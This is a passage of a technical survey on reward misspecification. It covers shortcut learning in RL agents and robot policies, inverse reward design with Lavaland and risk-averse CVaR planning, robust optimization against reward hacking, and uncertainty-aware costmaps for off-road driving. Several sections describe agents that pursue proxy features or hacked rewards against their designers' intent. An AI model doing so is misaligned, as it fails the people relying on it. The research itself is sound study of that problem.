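The direction $S^{\top}\phi$ depends only on the goal's features. The factor $(1 - \tau v)$ shrinks as the goal gains value and reaches zero at $v = 1/\tau$, where learning stops. A second stage of training starts from the $w$ that the first one left. If $w$ starts at zero, then after one stage on goal $\phi$ any other object $\phi'$ has the value

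$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi}{\phi^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi}$$

The diagonal entries of the fitted table $SS^{\top}$ are 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamond. The off-diagonal entries are −0.41 for red and cross, 0.35 for red and diamond, and −0.79 for cross and diamond. After training on a red cross, the cross shape therefore accounts for (8.88 − 0.41)/(8.88 + 4.52 − 0.82), or about 67 per cent, of the goal's value, and red for 33 per cent. After training on a red diamond, red accounts for 56 per cent and the diamond shape for 44 per cent. These shares match what the real agents did.

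With the same numbers, an old goal blocks learning about a new feature. For the agent trained on the red diamond, a red cross already has 42 per cent of its final value, mostly because it is red. Further training on the red cross adds only the remaining 58 per cent, split between red and the cross shape. Red ends up with about 75 per cent of the value and the cross shape with 25 per cent. When the agent trains only on the red cross, the cross shape gets 67 per cent.

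The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. On training sequences held out from fitting, its average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes are equally likely and 0.207 for a version that considers only the last goal. A version that ignores the order of the goals did almost as well, at 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation even though it matters in particular cases. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted two-stage agents far better than chance.

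These results come from one learning algorithm, one kind of network and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek give reason to worry about relying on a single seed. The greater influence of shape is also probably a property of these networks and pictures, since the agents in the yellow-line maze mostly followed colour. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may fail for goals that depend on combinations of features. The method of predicting choices from an agent's whole training history could apply more widely, but nobody has yet shown that it works for larger systems.

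### Why one feature outweighs another

Langosco and colleagues hypothesized that agents would learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. They suggested that a proxy could be easier because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback, as the keys did compared with the chests. Their experiments fit this hypothesis but did not isolate either factor.

A related cause is salience, or how strongly a feature registers with a given network. Salience depends on the surroundings as well as the feature. The color black did badly in mazes with black walls, where it barely distinguished the goal from its surroundings.

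A dominant feature can also suppress the learning of others, which researchers call gradient starvation. Once one feature predicts the reward well, little error remains to drive further changes, so other useful features stay weak. Suppose that Rob's sensor A signals a target with the number 3 and sensor B with the number 1. Gradient descent from zero then makes A's weight three times as large as B's, and since A's signal is also three times as large, A supplies 90 per cent of the prediction. On a disputed cell where only B reports a target, the predicted reward is 0.1. If the sensors used the same scale, it would be 0.5. The robot therefore follows A because of the units its signal uses, which are unrelated to its reliability.

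### Shortcuts in robot policies

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these models start from one already trained on images and text. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three such models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in their training data, but they came from different collections of recordings, and the test scene apparently resembled the collection with the can.

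The same researchers deliberately created this conflict with π0, a widely used robot policy. They trained it further on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the instruction for the second task with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first task. It did so competently, so the error came from using viewpoint as a shortcut, not from lost skill.

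Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how people assemble robot data. The largest open collection has more than a million episodes, but it consists of many smaller sets, each with its own scenes, cameras and tasks. For two equally large sets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, they measure how closely viewpoint and task go together by

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each set, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, then $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks in every combination, then $C = 4$ and $\bar{I} = 0.5$. More episodes of the same kind leave $\bar{I}$ unchanged. The formula shows only that a shortcut is available. To explain why policies take it, the authors suggest that viewpoints differ more between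 sets than instructions do, and that networks learn features with larger variation first.

The broadest test comes from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, who took ten policies trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. Averaged over the ten, success fell by 62 percentage points when the outside camera moved and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. It fell by 25 points for reworded instructions and 23 for new backgrounds. The success rates of four of the policies, in per cent, show how much the effects varied:

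| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

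We can't tell from these rates alone why a policy failed. A robot that misses a cup after the camera moves may have lost the skill of judging distance, or it may have reached competently for the cup's old position. Fei and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for failures after layout changes, because several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target had moved.

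OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped only modestly when instructions were reworded, apparently because the policy mostly ignored them. When the researchers left the instruction blank, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks and clearly worse only on long ones. When they changed the target in the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

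*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) confirms this by recording where robot arms tried to grasp. When the arms were given the instruction from training, their grasps clustered around the usual object. When they were told to take a different object, their grasps were spread over both that object and the usual one. With no instruction, the grasps still centred on the usual object. Grasp locations are better evidence of a shortcut than success rates, because a loss of skill alone would not draw the arm to the usual object.

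More varied training data helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes, and its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed arm pose. The same software generated the training and test variations, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of change.

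The starting model seems to matter too. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that policies trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks still beat earlier ones on LIBERO-Plus, and attributes this to a strong underlying vision-language model. Neither improvement shows whether the robots now follow their instructions, because a policy can score well on reworded instructions without using them. Swapping the target, as with the soup and the sauce, tests this more directly.

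## Inferring the intended reward from the one the designer wrote

The agents in the last section each acted on a single weighting of their features, even where training gave no reason to prefer it to others. An agent could instead keep every weighting consistent with its training and choose actions that are acceptable under all of them. *Inverse Reward Design*, the paper that introduced Alice and Rob, gives a method for this when a designer has written the reward by hand. Rob treats Alice's proxy reward as evidence about her intended reward, taking into account the maps on which she tested it.

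Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand ordinary speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, Rob works out which intended rewards would have led Alice to write this proxy for those maps. The maps contained no lava, so the lack of a lava penalty is no evidence of whether she minds lava. If they had contained lava, the missing penalty would suggest that she didn't mind it.

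### From the proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward. To use it, Rob needs a set of rewards that Alice might intend, a set of proxies she might have written, a model $\tilde{M}$ of the training environment, and a model of how a robot behaves there when given each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a nearly optimal robot, which follows trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde{w}^{\top}\phi(\xi))$.

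Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average feature totals of the trajectories that proxy $\tilde{w}$ produces in training. If Alice's intended weights are $w$, she values that behaviour at $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$. The likelihood, meaning the probability that she writes $\tilde{w}$ when she intends $w$, is then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}, \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_v)\,dv$$

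where $v$ runs over all the proxies that she could have written and $\phi_v$ is the average feature totals that $v$ would produce. The number $\beta$ measures her reliability. At $\beta = 0$ she picks proxies at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior $P(w)$, the probability that Rob gave to $w$ before seeing the proxy, and so yields the posterior:

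$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

On a map without lava, every trajectory has a lava total of zero, whichever proxy produced it. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde{Z}(w)$. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. This holds for every value of $\beta$, so Rob learns nothing about lava by trusting Alice more.

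Similarly, because the two sensors always agree in training, Alice's proxy narrows down only the sum of their weights. The prior alone determines how Rob divides that sum between them.

The likelihood treats Alice's mistakes as random, and a mistake as less likely the more it harms her results in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors, which their model doesn't cover. Even experts may have difficulty designing rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) recruited 11 practitioners to test an aid for choosing between reward functions, using a simulated task in which earlier researchers had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards.

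One response is to make the designer's job easier. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy $\tilde{w}_i$ for each training environment $\tilde{M}_i$ and combine them:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

They compared this with the usual practice of tuning one reward until it works in every environment. In studies with a grid world and a simulated or real robot-arm task, people using separate proxies took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and the results had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Separate proxies helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, the researchers showed the 30 participants the desired route and asked them to write a reward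 that produced it, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

The product treats the proxies as independent pieces of evidence, given the intended reward. They aren't independent if the designer repeats a mistake across proxies. If the same mistake makes each of five proxies favour a wrong reward by two to one, Rob favours it by 32 to 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does not model the designer's errors this way. It keeps her proxy, collects people's preferences between the resulting behaviour and that of a reference policy, and corrects the proxy only on transitions to which it wrongly gave a high reward.

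### The normalising constant

For each intended reward, $\tilde{Z}(w)$ makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to one. Its value depends on the intended reward, so Rob can't leave it out.

Suppose Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends Rob over dirt and one that sends him over grass, and she writes the first. Under intended reward A, the dirt route is worth 2 and the grass route 0. Under B, both are worth 102. With $\beta = 1$, she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.88 if she intended A and 0.5 if she intended B. If Rob considered A and B equally likely beforehand, he now gives A a probability of 0.64. Without the normalizing constant, he would favour B by a factor of $e^{100}$, only because both routes score highly under B.

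The constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is a sum over proxies, and it does not cancel when Rob compares two candidate rewards. It is easy to confuse with the denominator in Bayes' rule, as one reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did at first. That denominator sums probabilities over intended rewards, so it is the same for every $w$ and cancels in the comparison.

Calculating it exactly is rarely possible, because the number of proxies is infinite or very large and Rob must solve a planning problem to find $\phi_v$ for each one. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations.

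The first replaces the integral with a sample of $N$ proxies. Rob plans with each of them and records the resulting feature totals $\phi_i$. For each candidate $w$ he then calculates

$$\hat{Z}(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i)$$

He can reuse the sampled plans for every candidate, but $\phi_w$, the totals that result from planning with $w$ itself, requires a new plan each time. The authors found that adding this term helped. The likely reason is that the best behaviour for $w$ contributes heavily to the integral, and a random sample can easily miss it. (The preprint prints the first term as $w^{\top}\phi_w$, without the exponential. The published paper restores the exponential but has no $\beta$ in that term, which also looks like a misprint unless $\beta = 1$.)

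The second approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

With this constant, Rob gets the same posterior as he would from inverse reinforcement learning on $\beta$ demonstrations with average feature totals $\tilde{\phi}$. He works out how Alice's proxy would make him behave on her training map, then can use an existing algorithm to infer her reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. These imagined demonstrations contain no lava either, so the lava weight remains as uncertain as before.

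### Crossing the lava or going round it

A posterior does not yet tell Rob where to go. As an illustration, suppose that each step costs 1 and that two routes lead to the target. The short one takes 5 steps and crosses one lava cell. The detour takes 8 steps over familiar ground. Rob's prior gives the lava weight the values −10, 0 and +10 with equal probability, and training has left these probabilities unchanged. (The reward for reaching the target is the same on both routes, so the table omits it.)

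| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | +5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

If Rob maximises the average reward, he crosses the lava. The reward is linear in the weights, so this is the same as planning with the average lava weight, which is 0. He would have done the same with a proxy that ignored lava, so representing his uncertainty has made no difference. If he instead chooses the route with the better worst case, he takes the detour.

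*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an agent that learns from demonstrations. The agent knew the reward of every tile on its map except one, for which its prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it planned with the average of its posterior, it valued cutting through the unknown tile at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it cut through. When it subtracted two standard deviations, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7 and it went round.

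Worst-case planning considers only the possibilities in the prior. If Rob's prior had allowed lava weights of −1, 0 and +1, the short route's worst case would have been −6, and he would have crossed the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. There is no general way to choose the prior, so someone has to decide how bad an unknown thing could be before anyone knows what it is.

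Rob's caution also depends on knowing which maps Alice used. Suppose he wrongly assumes that she tested her proxy on the map with these two routes, lava included, and could have written a proxy that produced either route. Her choice of a proxy that leads across the lava then looks deliberate. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the harmful weight falls from one in three to about one in 2,000, and a few hundred samples from the posterior would probably not include it. If Rob instead considers it equally likely that Alice tested with or without lava, the harmful weight keeps a probability of about 15 per cent, and he still takes the detour when he plans for the worst case. An agent that is unsure where its reward came from should therefore spread its belief over several possible training environments.

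### The disputed cell

The same reasoning applies when the sensors disagree. Suppose a target is worth 10 and Rob's posterior leaves three ways to divide that value between the sensors: all on sensor 1, half on each, or all on sensor 2. A cell two steps away looks like a target only to sensor 2, while another cell eight steps away looks like a target to both.

After Rob subtracts the penalty for the steps, the nearby cell is worth −2, 3 or 8, depending on the division, with an average of 3 and a worst case of −2. The distant cell is worth 10 − 8 = 2 under all three divisions. Rob therefore goes to the nearby cell, where the sensors disagree, when planning for the average case, and to the distant cell, where they agree, when planning for the worst case.

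Rob avoids the disputed cell without learning which sensor is right, which works here because he can reach a target that both sensors agree on. If the disputed cell were the only candidate, he would avoid it even if it were a real target. If both sensors mistook the same lava for a target, all three divisions would give it the full 10 points, so planning for the worst case would not protect him.

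### Between the average and the worst case

The most common objection to worst-case planning is that it makes an agent too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it plans for the worst case would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. In the lava example, the detour leaves Rob 7 points better off when lava is harmful, but 3 points worse off when it is harmless and 13 points worse off when it is valuable.

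Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes. A mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do much less harm, and it would clean badly if it avoided every patch of red flooring in case the patch was lava.

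Their method lets the designer choose a point between the two extremes. It uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average result over the worst few per cent of possibilities. With $\alpha = 0.95$, for example, it averages over the worst 5 per cent. If $\psi(\pi, R)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does when the intended reward is $R$, the agent maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

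The agent plans for the average case when $\lambda = 1$ and for only the worst few per cent of possibilities when $\lambda = 0$. In the lava example, the worst 5 per cent of possibilities all have a lava weight of −10, so the short route scores $-5\lambda - 15(1-\lambda)$. This is better than the detour's −8 when $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

CVaR also depends on how probable the bad possibilities are, which a strict worst case ignores. Suppose Rob gives the weight −10 a probability of only 1 per cent, and is otherwise sure that lava is harmless. Lava is then harmful in one fifth of the worst 5 per cent and harmless in the rest, so the short route's CVaR is (−15 − 4 × 5)/5 = −7. Rob crosses even with $\lambda = 0$, whereas a strict worst-case planner still takes the detour. If the possible harm is large enough, though, Rob takes the detour even when planning by the average, because a 1 per cent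 chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the short route's average to −15.

When the prior has no lower limit, planning for the strict worst case also makes the robot more cautious simply because it draws more samples. If the lava weight follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of ten samples is about −15 on average, and the lowest of a thousand is about −32. CVaR instead converges to a fixed value as the number of samples grows.

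In one experiment, Brown and colleagues gave an agent a simulated machine whose parts were expensive to replace but could fail if left in place, at an unknown and possibly very high cost. When the agent planned for the average case, it never replaced any parts. With $\lambda = 0$, it sometimes replaced middle-aged parts and always replaced parts in the oldest state. With intermediate values of $\lambda$, average performance was slightly lower, but losses in the worst cases were much smaller.

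The method works with any posterior over rewards, including one from inverse reward design. The original version, which finds the best policy by linear programming, requires a finite number of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Neither version includes a way to choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Brown and colleagues state that their algorithm does not guarantee safety.

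### One worst case for the trajectory or one for each step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used strict worst-case planning over a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ sampled from the posterior. There are two ways to do this. Rob can look for the worst weights for a trajectory as a whole,

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

or for each state along the way separately:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\sum_{s_t \in \xi}\,\min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

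Taking the worst case for each cell separately is more pessimistic than taking it over the whole trajectory. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and Rob has two sampled reward functions. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice +10, and in the other the values are reversed. Over the whole trajectory, the two cells cancel under either sample, for a total of 0. Taken separately, each cell counts as −10, for a total of −20, although neither sample makes both cells bad.

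The pessimistic version is easier to compute because it gives every state a fixed reward, that state's worst case, and Rob can plan with this reward in the ordinary way. The worst case for a whole trajectory does not break down into rewards for single states, so planning with it requires a different method, such as linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case for each step was also substantially more robust than taking it for the whole path. The authors suspect this is because the posterior sample was small. To show that a whole path is dangerous, a single sample must assign low reward to every kind of terrain on it. Suppose a path crosses five unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each sample independently assigns low reward to each kind with probability one third. There is then only a 34 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred samples assigns low reward to all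 five. When the worst case is taken step by step, it can come from a different sample for each terrain, and a hundred samples are almost certain to cover all five.

### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

The zero point of a feature is often arbitrary. For any one sampled weight, adding a constant to the feature's total changes every trajectory's score by the same amount, so the choice of zero point doesn't affect average-case planning. It does affect worst-case planning, because that amount differs between sampled weights.

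Suppose Rob doesn't know whether Alice prefers high or low ground, so the weight on altitude is either +1 or −1. Measured from sea level, one route is at a height of 3 and the other at 1. Their worst cases are −3 and −1, so Rob takes the low route. If he measures from a summit at a height of 4, the same routes are at −1 and −3. Their worst cases are now −1 and −3, so he takes the high route, even though only the point from which he measures has changed.

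To remove this dependence, Rob can score each trajectory relative to something else under the same weights. He then maximises the worst case of $w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi) - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the value of the reference under $w_i$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- The initial state. Rob then tends to stay where he is when his uncertainty is high.
- The average feature totals from training, so that $c_i = w_i^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$. Rob then tries to reproduce what he would have encountered on Alice's maps.
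- All the trajectories available on the new map, with $c_i = \log\int \exp(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$. Rob then prefers trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sampled reward.

The training totals worked best in their tests. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let Rob find a route much like his old ones. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For example, staying put is a reasonable default for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

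Measuring performance against a reference can determine whether a cautious agent avoids the unfamiliar at all. In another experiment by Brown and colleagues, an agent saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells and avoided red ones, and then had to reach the exit from a start where the shortest route crossed red. With $\lambda = 0$ and no reference, the agent took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the longer route had more of them. When the researchers instead measured performance relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so a large penalty for white would lower both scores, while a large penalty for red would lower only the agent's.

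### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in a simulated grid world, Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, apart from the targets. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared how often a robot entered lava when it followed the proxy literally and when it used each of the two approximations and then planned for the worst case.

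The task had four versions. In the first, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, and the proxy's lava weight was arbitrary. The second was the sensor-disagreement variant, in which the disputed cells were lava. In both, the researchers drew the proxy at random, and the robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot.

In the other two versions, the robot had no feature for lava and instead observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution that depended on the terrain. In the third version, the researchers built the proxy by fitting a linear reward on these numbers to Alice's usual values for 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The results were close to those of the simpler versions. Some weightings of the 50 numbers would penalise lava without changing the robot's behaviour in training, so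 they had about the same posterior probability as Alice's own weighting, and worst-case planning took them into account.

In the fourth version, a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy scored the labels. This was much harder for every robot. On a map with many lava cells, the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one of them a target, which the literal robot would then seek out. The robots that used inverse reward design had to find a linear reward on the 50 numbers that matched the training behaviour, and work out how uncertain to be about that reward. This was difficult because the behaviour came from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

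The method did worst on the fourth version, which is the closest to Alice's robot as first described and to many real systems, in which a perception program passes labels to a planner. Results on the first two versions may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same two sets of features to choose their planning method. All four versions are small simulations with artificial designers, and a reviewer asked to see the method applied to a real problem with a reward from a person.

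Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also name the linear reward as a key limitation, and give coding terrain by its colour as an example. Suppose that Rob's only features are the amounts of red and green light from a cell. Leaving dirt aside, grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, an equal mix of both. To give grass −0.2 and the target 1, a weighted sum must have a weight of −0.2 on green and 1.2 on red, which makes lava worth 1.2, more than the target. Grass and the target fix both weights, so no linear reward can match Alice's wishes about all three. If Rob's posterior concentrates on the reward that fits, even planning for the worst case sends him into the lava.

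### Worst cases without a model of the designer

More recent research keeps the idea of planning for the worst compatible reward but drops the assumptions about how a designer chooses a proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. They assume only that the proxy and the intended reward have a correlation of $r$ in the situations this policy visits. The agent then looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward that satisfies this condition.

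Let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy, rescaled so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. For a policy $\pi$ that visits only situations which the reference policy also visits, the worst case works out as

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

if the intended reward is on the same scale. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations that $\pi$ visits, and its actions in them, differ from those of the reference policy, which itself scores 0. Consider a policy with an average proxy reward of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2. If $r = 0.9$, its worst case is about 0.46, so it is sure to improve on the reference policy. If $r = 0.4$, the worst case is about −0.52, and the agent does better to stay close to what people already do.

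This formula does not cover lava. In situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on the intended reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. A planner that strictly guards against the worst case would never enter unfamiliar terrain, however promising it looked. This is the same as the pot-of-gold problem, except that there is no prior to moderate it.

Another version, meant to reduce such over-caution, assumes a linear reward with known features and no negative weights. Its solution requires that, in the situations the reference policy visits, no feature is always zero and no two features are identical. A lava feature that is always zero and a pair of sensors that always agree both violate this requirement. The linear version therefore excludes by assumption the undetermined weights that cause Rob's difficulties.

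Liu and colleagues tested their methods on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. Their policies did better in the worst case than policies from an earlier method that only penalises departures from the reference policy. However, when a policy entered situations that the reference policy had never visited, the researchers excluded those trajectories from the evaluation and reported separately how often this happened. The results therefore provide evidence about imperfect proxies in familiar situations, but little about novel terrain. The researchers also know of no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose control.

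A theoretical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests a limit to what an agent can infer from a reward that someone writes once and never revises. The paper considers an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, and proves a lower bound on how much information about the intended reward the score must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The bound is inversely proportional to the chance that a given outcome is attainable. If that chance is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million acceptable outcomes so that at least one will be attainable.

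The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other, or at most only about others in the same group. Alice's reward values every dirt cell alike, so the bound doesn't apply directly to Lavaland. Where the assumptions hold, the bound covers any single reward that an agent calculates from what the designer supplied, including the average of a posterior, so better inference of that reward from the same information would not avoid it.

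Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should instead keep learning what people want while they act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also expected that an agent would use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer next. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) developed their method in that direction.

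## Recognising unfamiliar ground and driving cautiously on it

In the hardest version of Lavaland, a classifier labelled lava as grass, dirt or target, so its labels gave no sign that the ground was unusual. A real robot can lose evidence that the ground is unusual at several points between its sensors and its choice of route. Even if it keeps that evidence, it must respond suitably.

### From laser readings to a route

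Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, built a complete navigation system for an all-terrain vehicle. The vehicle's lidar measured distances with laser pulses and returned a cloud of points. Software sorted the points into a map 80 metres square, made of half-metre cells, and calculated 12 features for each cell, including the slope, the roughness, the height of anything standing on the ground, and a marker for cells with no points.

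A neural network then turned the features into a cost map, which gives every cell a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. (A cost is a reward with the opposite sign.) To choose a route, the planner simulated 512 candidate trajectories, each nine seconds long, and used them to search for a trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} C(s) + \kappa\,\lVert x_T - x_g \rVert$$

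where $C(s)$ is the cost of the cell at each step, $x_T$ is the trajectory's end point, $x_g$ is the goal and $\kappa$ sets how much it matters to finish near the goal.

The marker for empty cells covers only missing measurements. Unfamiliar ground that reflects the laser will usually produce 12 ordinary-looking numbers, and the network will assign it a cost as it does for any other cell. The system therefore needs a separate estimate of how far to trust that cost.

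### Noise and ignorance

The cost of crossing terrain can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is that outcomes can vary even when the sensor readings are the same. On a wet slope, a robot may slip on one crossing and not on the next, even if the lidar readings are identical. After a thousand crossings, it could estimate very precisely how often it slips but still couldn't predict whether it would slip on the next one. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More data of the same kind will not remove it, although a new sensor, such as one that measures moisture, might. The second reason is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the robot's lack of knowledge. If the robot has never tried a type of ground, a few crossings could remove most of this uncertainty.

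One common way to estimate both is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that differ in their random starting weights or in the order of their training examples. Suppose that each of $K$ networks predicts an average cost $\mu_k$ for a cell and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ around it. If $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of the $\mu_k$, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2$$

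The left-hand sum estimates noise, and the right-hand sum, the networks' disagreement, estimates ignorance. If two networks both predict a cost of 5 with a variance of 9 for the wet slope, all the uncertainty is noise. If they predict 1 and 9 for a strange crust, each with a variance of 1, the noise is 1 and the disagreement is 16, so it would be worth sending someone to look at the crust.

Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks, each of which predicts a single cost, so their system measures only disagreement. They combined the 16 costs for each cell with conditional value at risk, the same measure that Brown and colleagues used for rewards:

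$$\text{CVaR}_{\nu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c \mid c \geq \text{VaR}_{\nu}\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the cell and $\text{VaR}_{\nu}$ is the level below which a fraction $\nu$ of the predictions fall. At $\nu = 0$ the result is the ordinary average. At $\nu = 0.9$ it is the average of the highest tenth, so with 16 networks it depends on only one or two of them. The researchers also allowed negative values of $\nu$, which average the lowest costs and make the vehicle take more risks.

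Suppose 14 networks give a cell of tall grass a cost of 1 and two give it 9. The average is 2, but the cost at $\nu = 0.9$ is 9, so a cautious vehicle will take a much longer detour to avoid the grass.

### Why a network can be confident about ground it has never seen

A classifier has to divide its probability among the labels it was built with. Suppose one separates dirt from grass by a score $s$ and gives dirt a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. If typical dirt scores 3, its probability of being dirt is 95 per cent. Ground twice as far from the boundary on the same side scores 6 and gets a probability of 99.8 per cent, although it may resemble no dirt in the training data. The classifier's confidence depends on distance from the boundary, so it can rise as the input becomes stranger.

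Cost networks have a related problem. Triest and colleagues trained theirs by inverse reinforcement learning on about an hour of human driving. Training compares where the human went with where the planner would go under the current cost map. It raises the cost of cells only the planner visits and lowers the cost of cells only the human visits. Cells that neither visits are not corrected directly, so their cost depends on what the network learned from other cells. The researchers warn that networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters can make confident errors on terrain that the training drives rarely visited.

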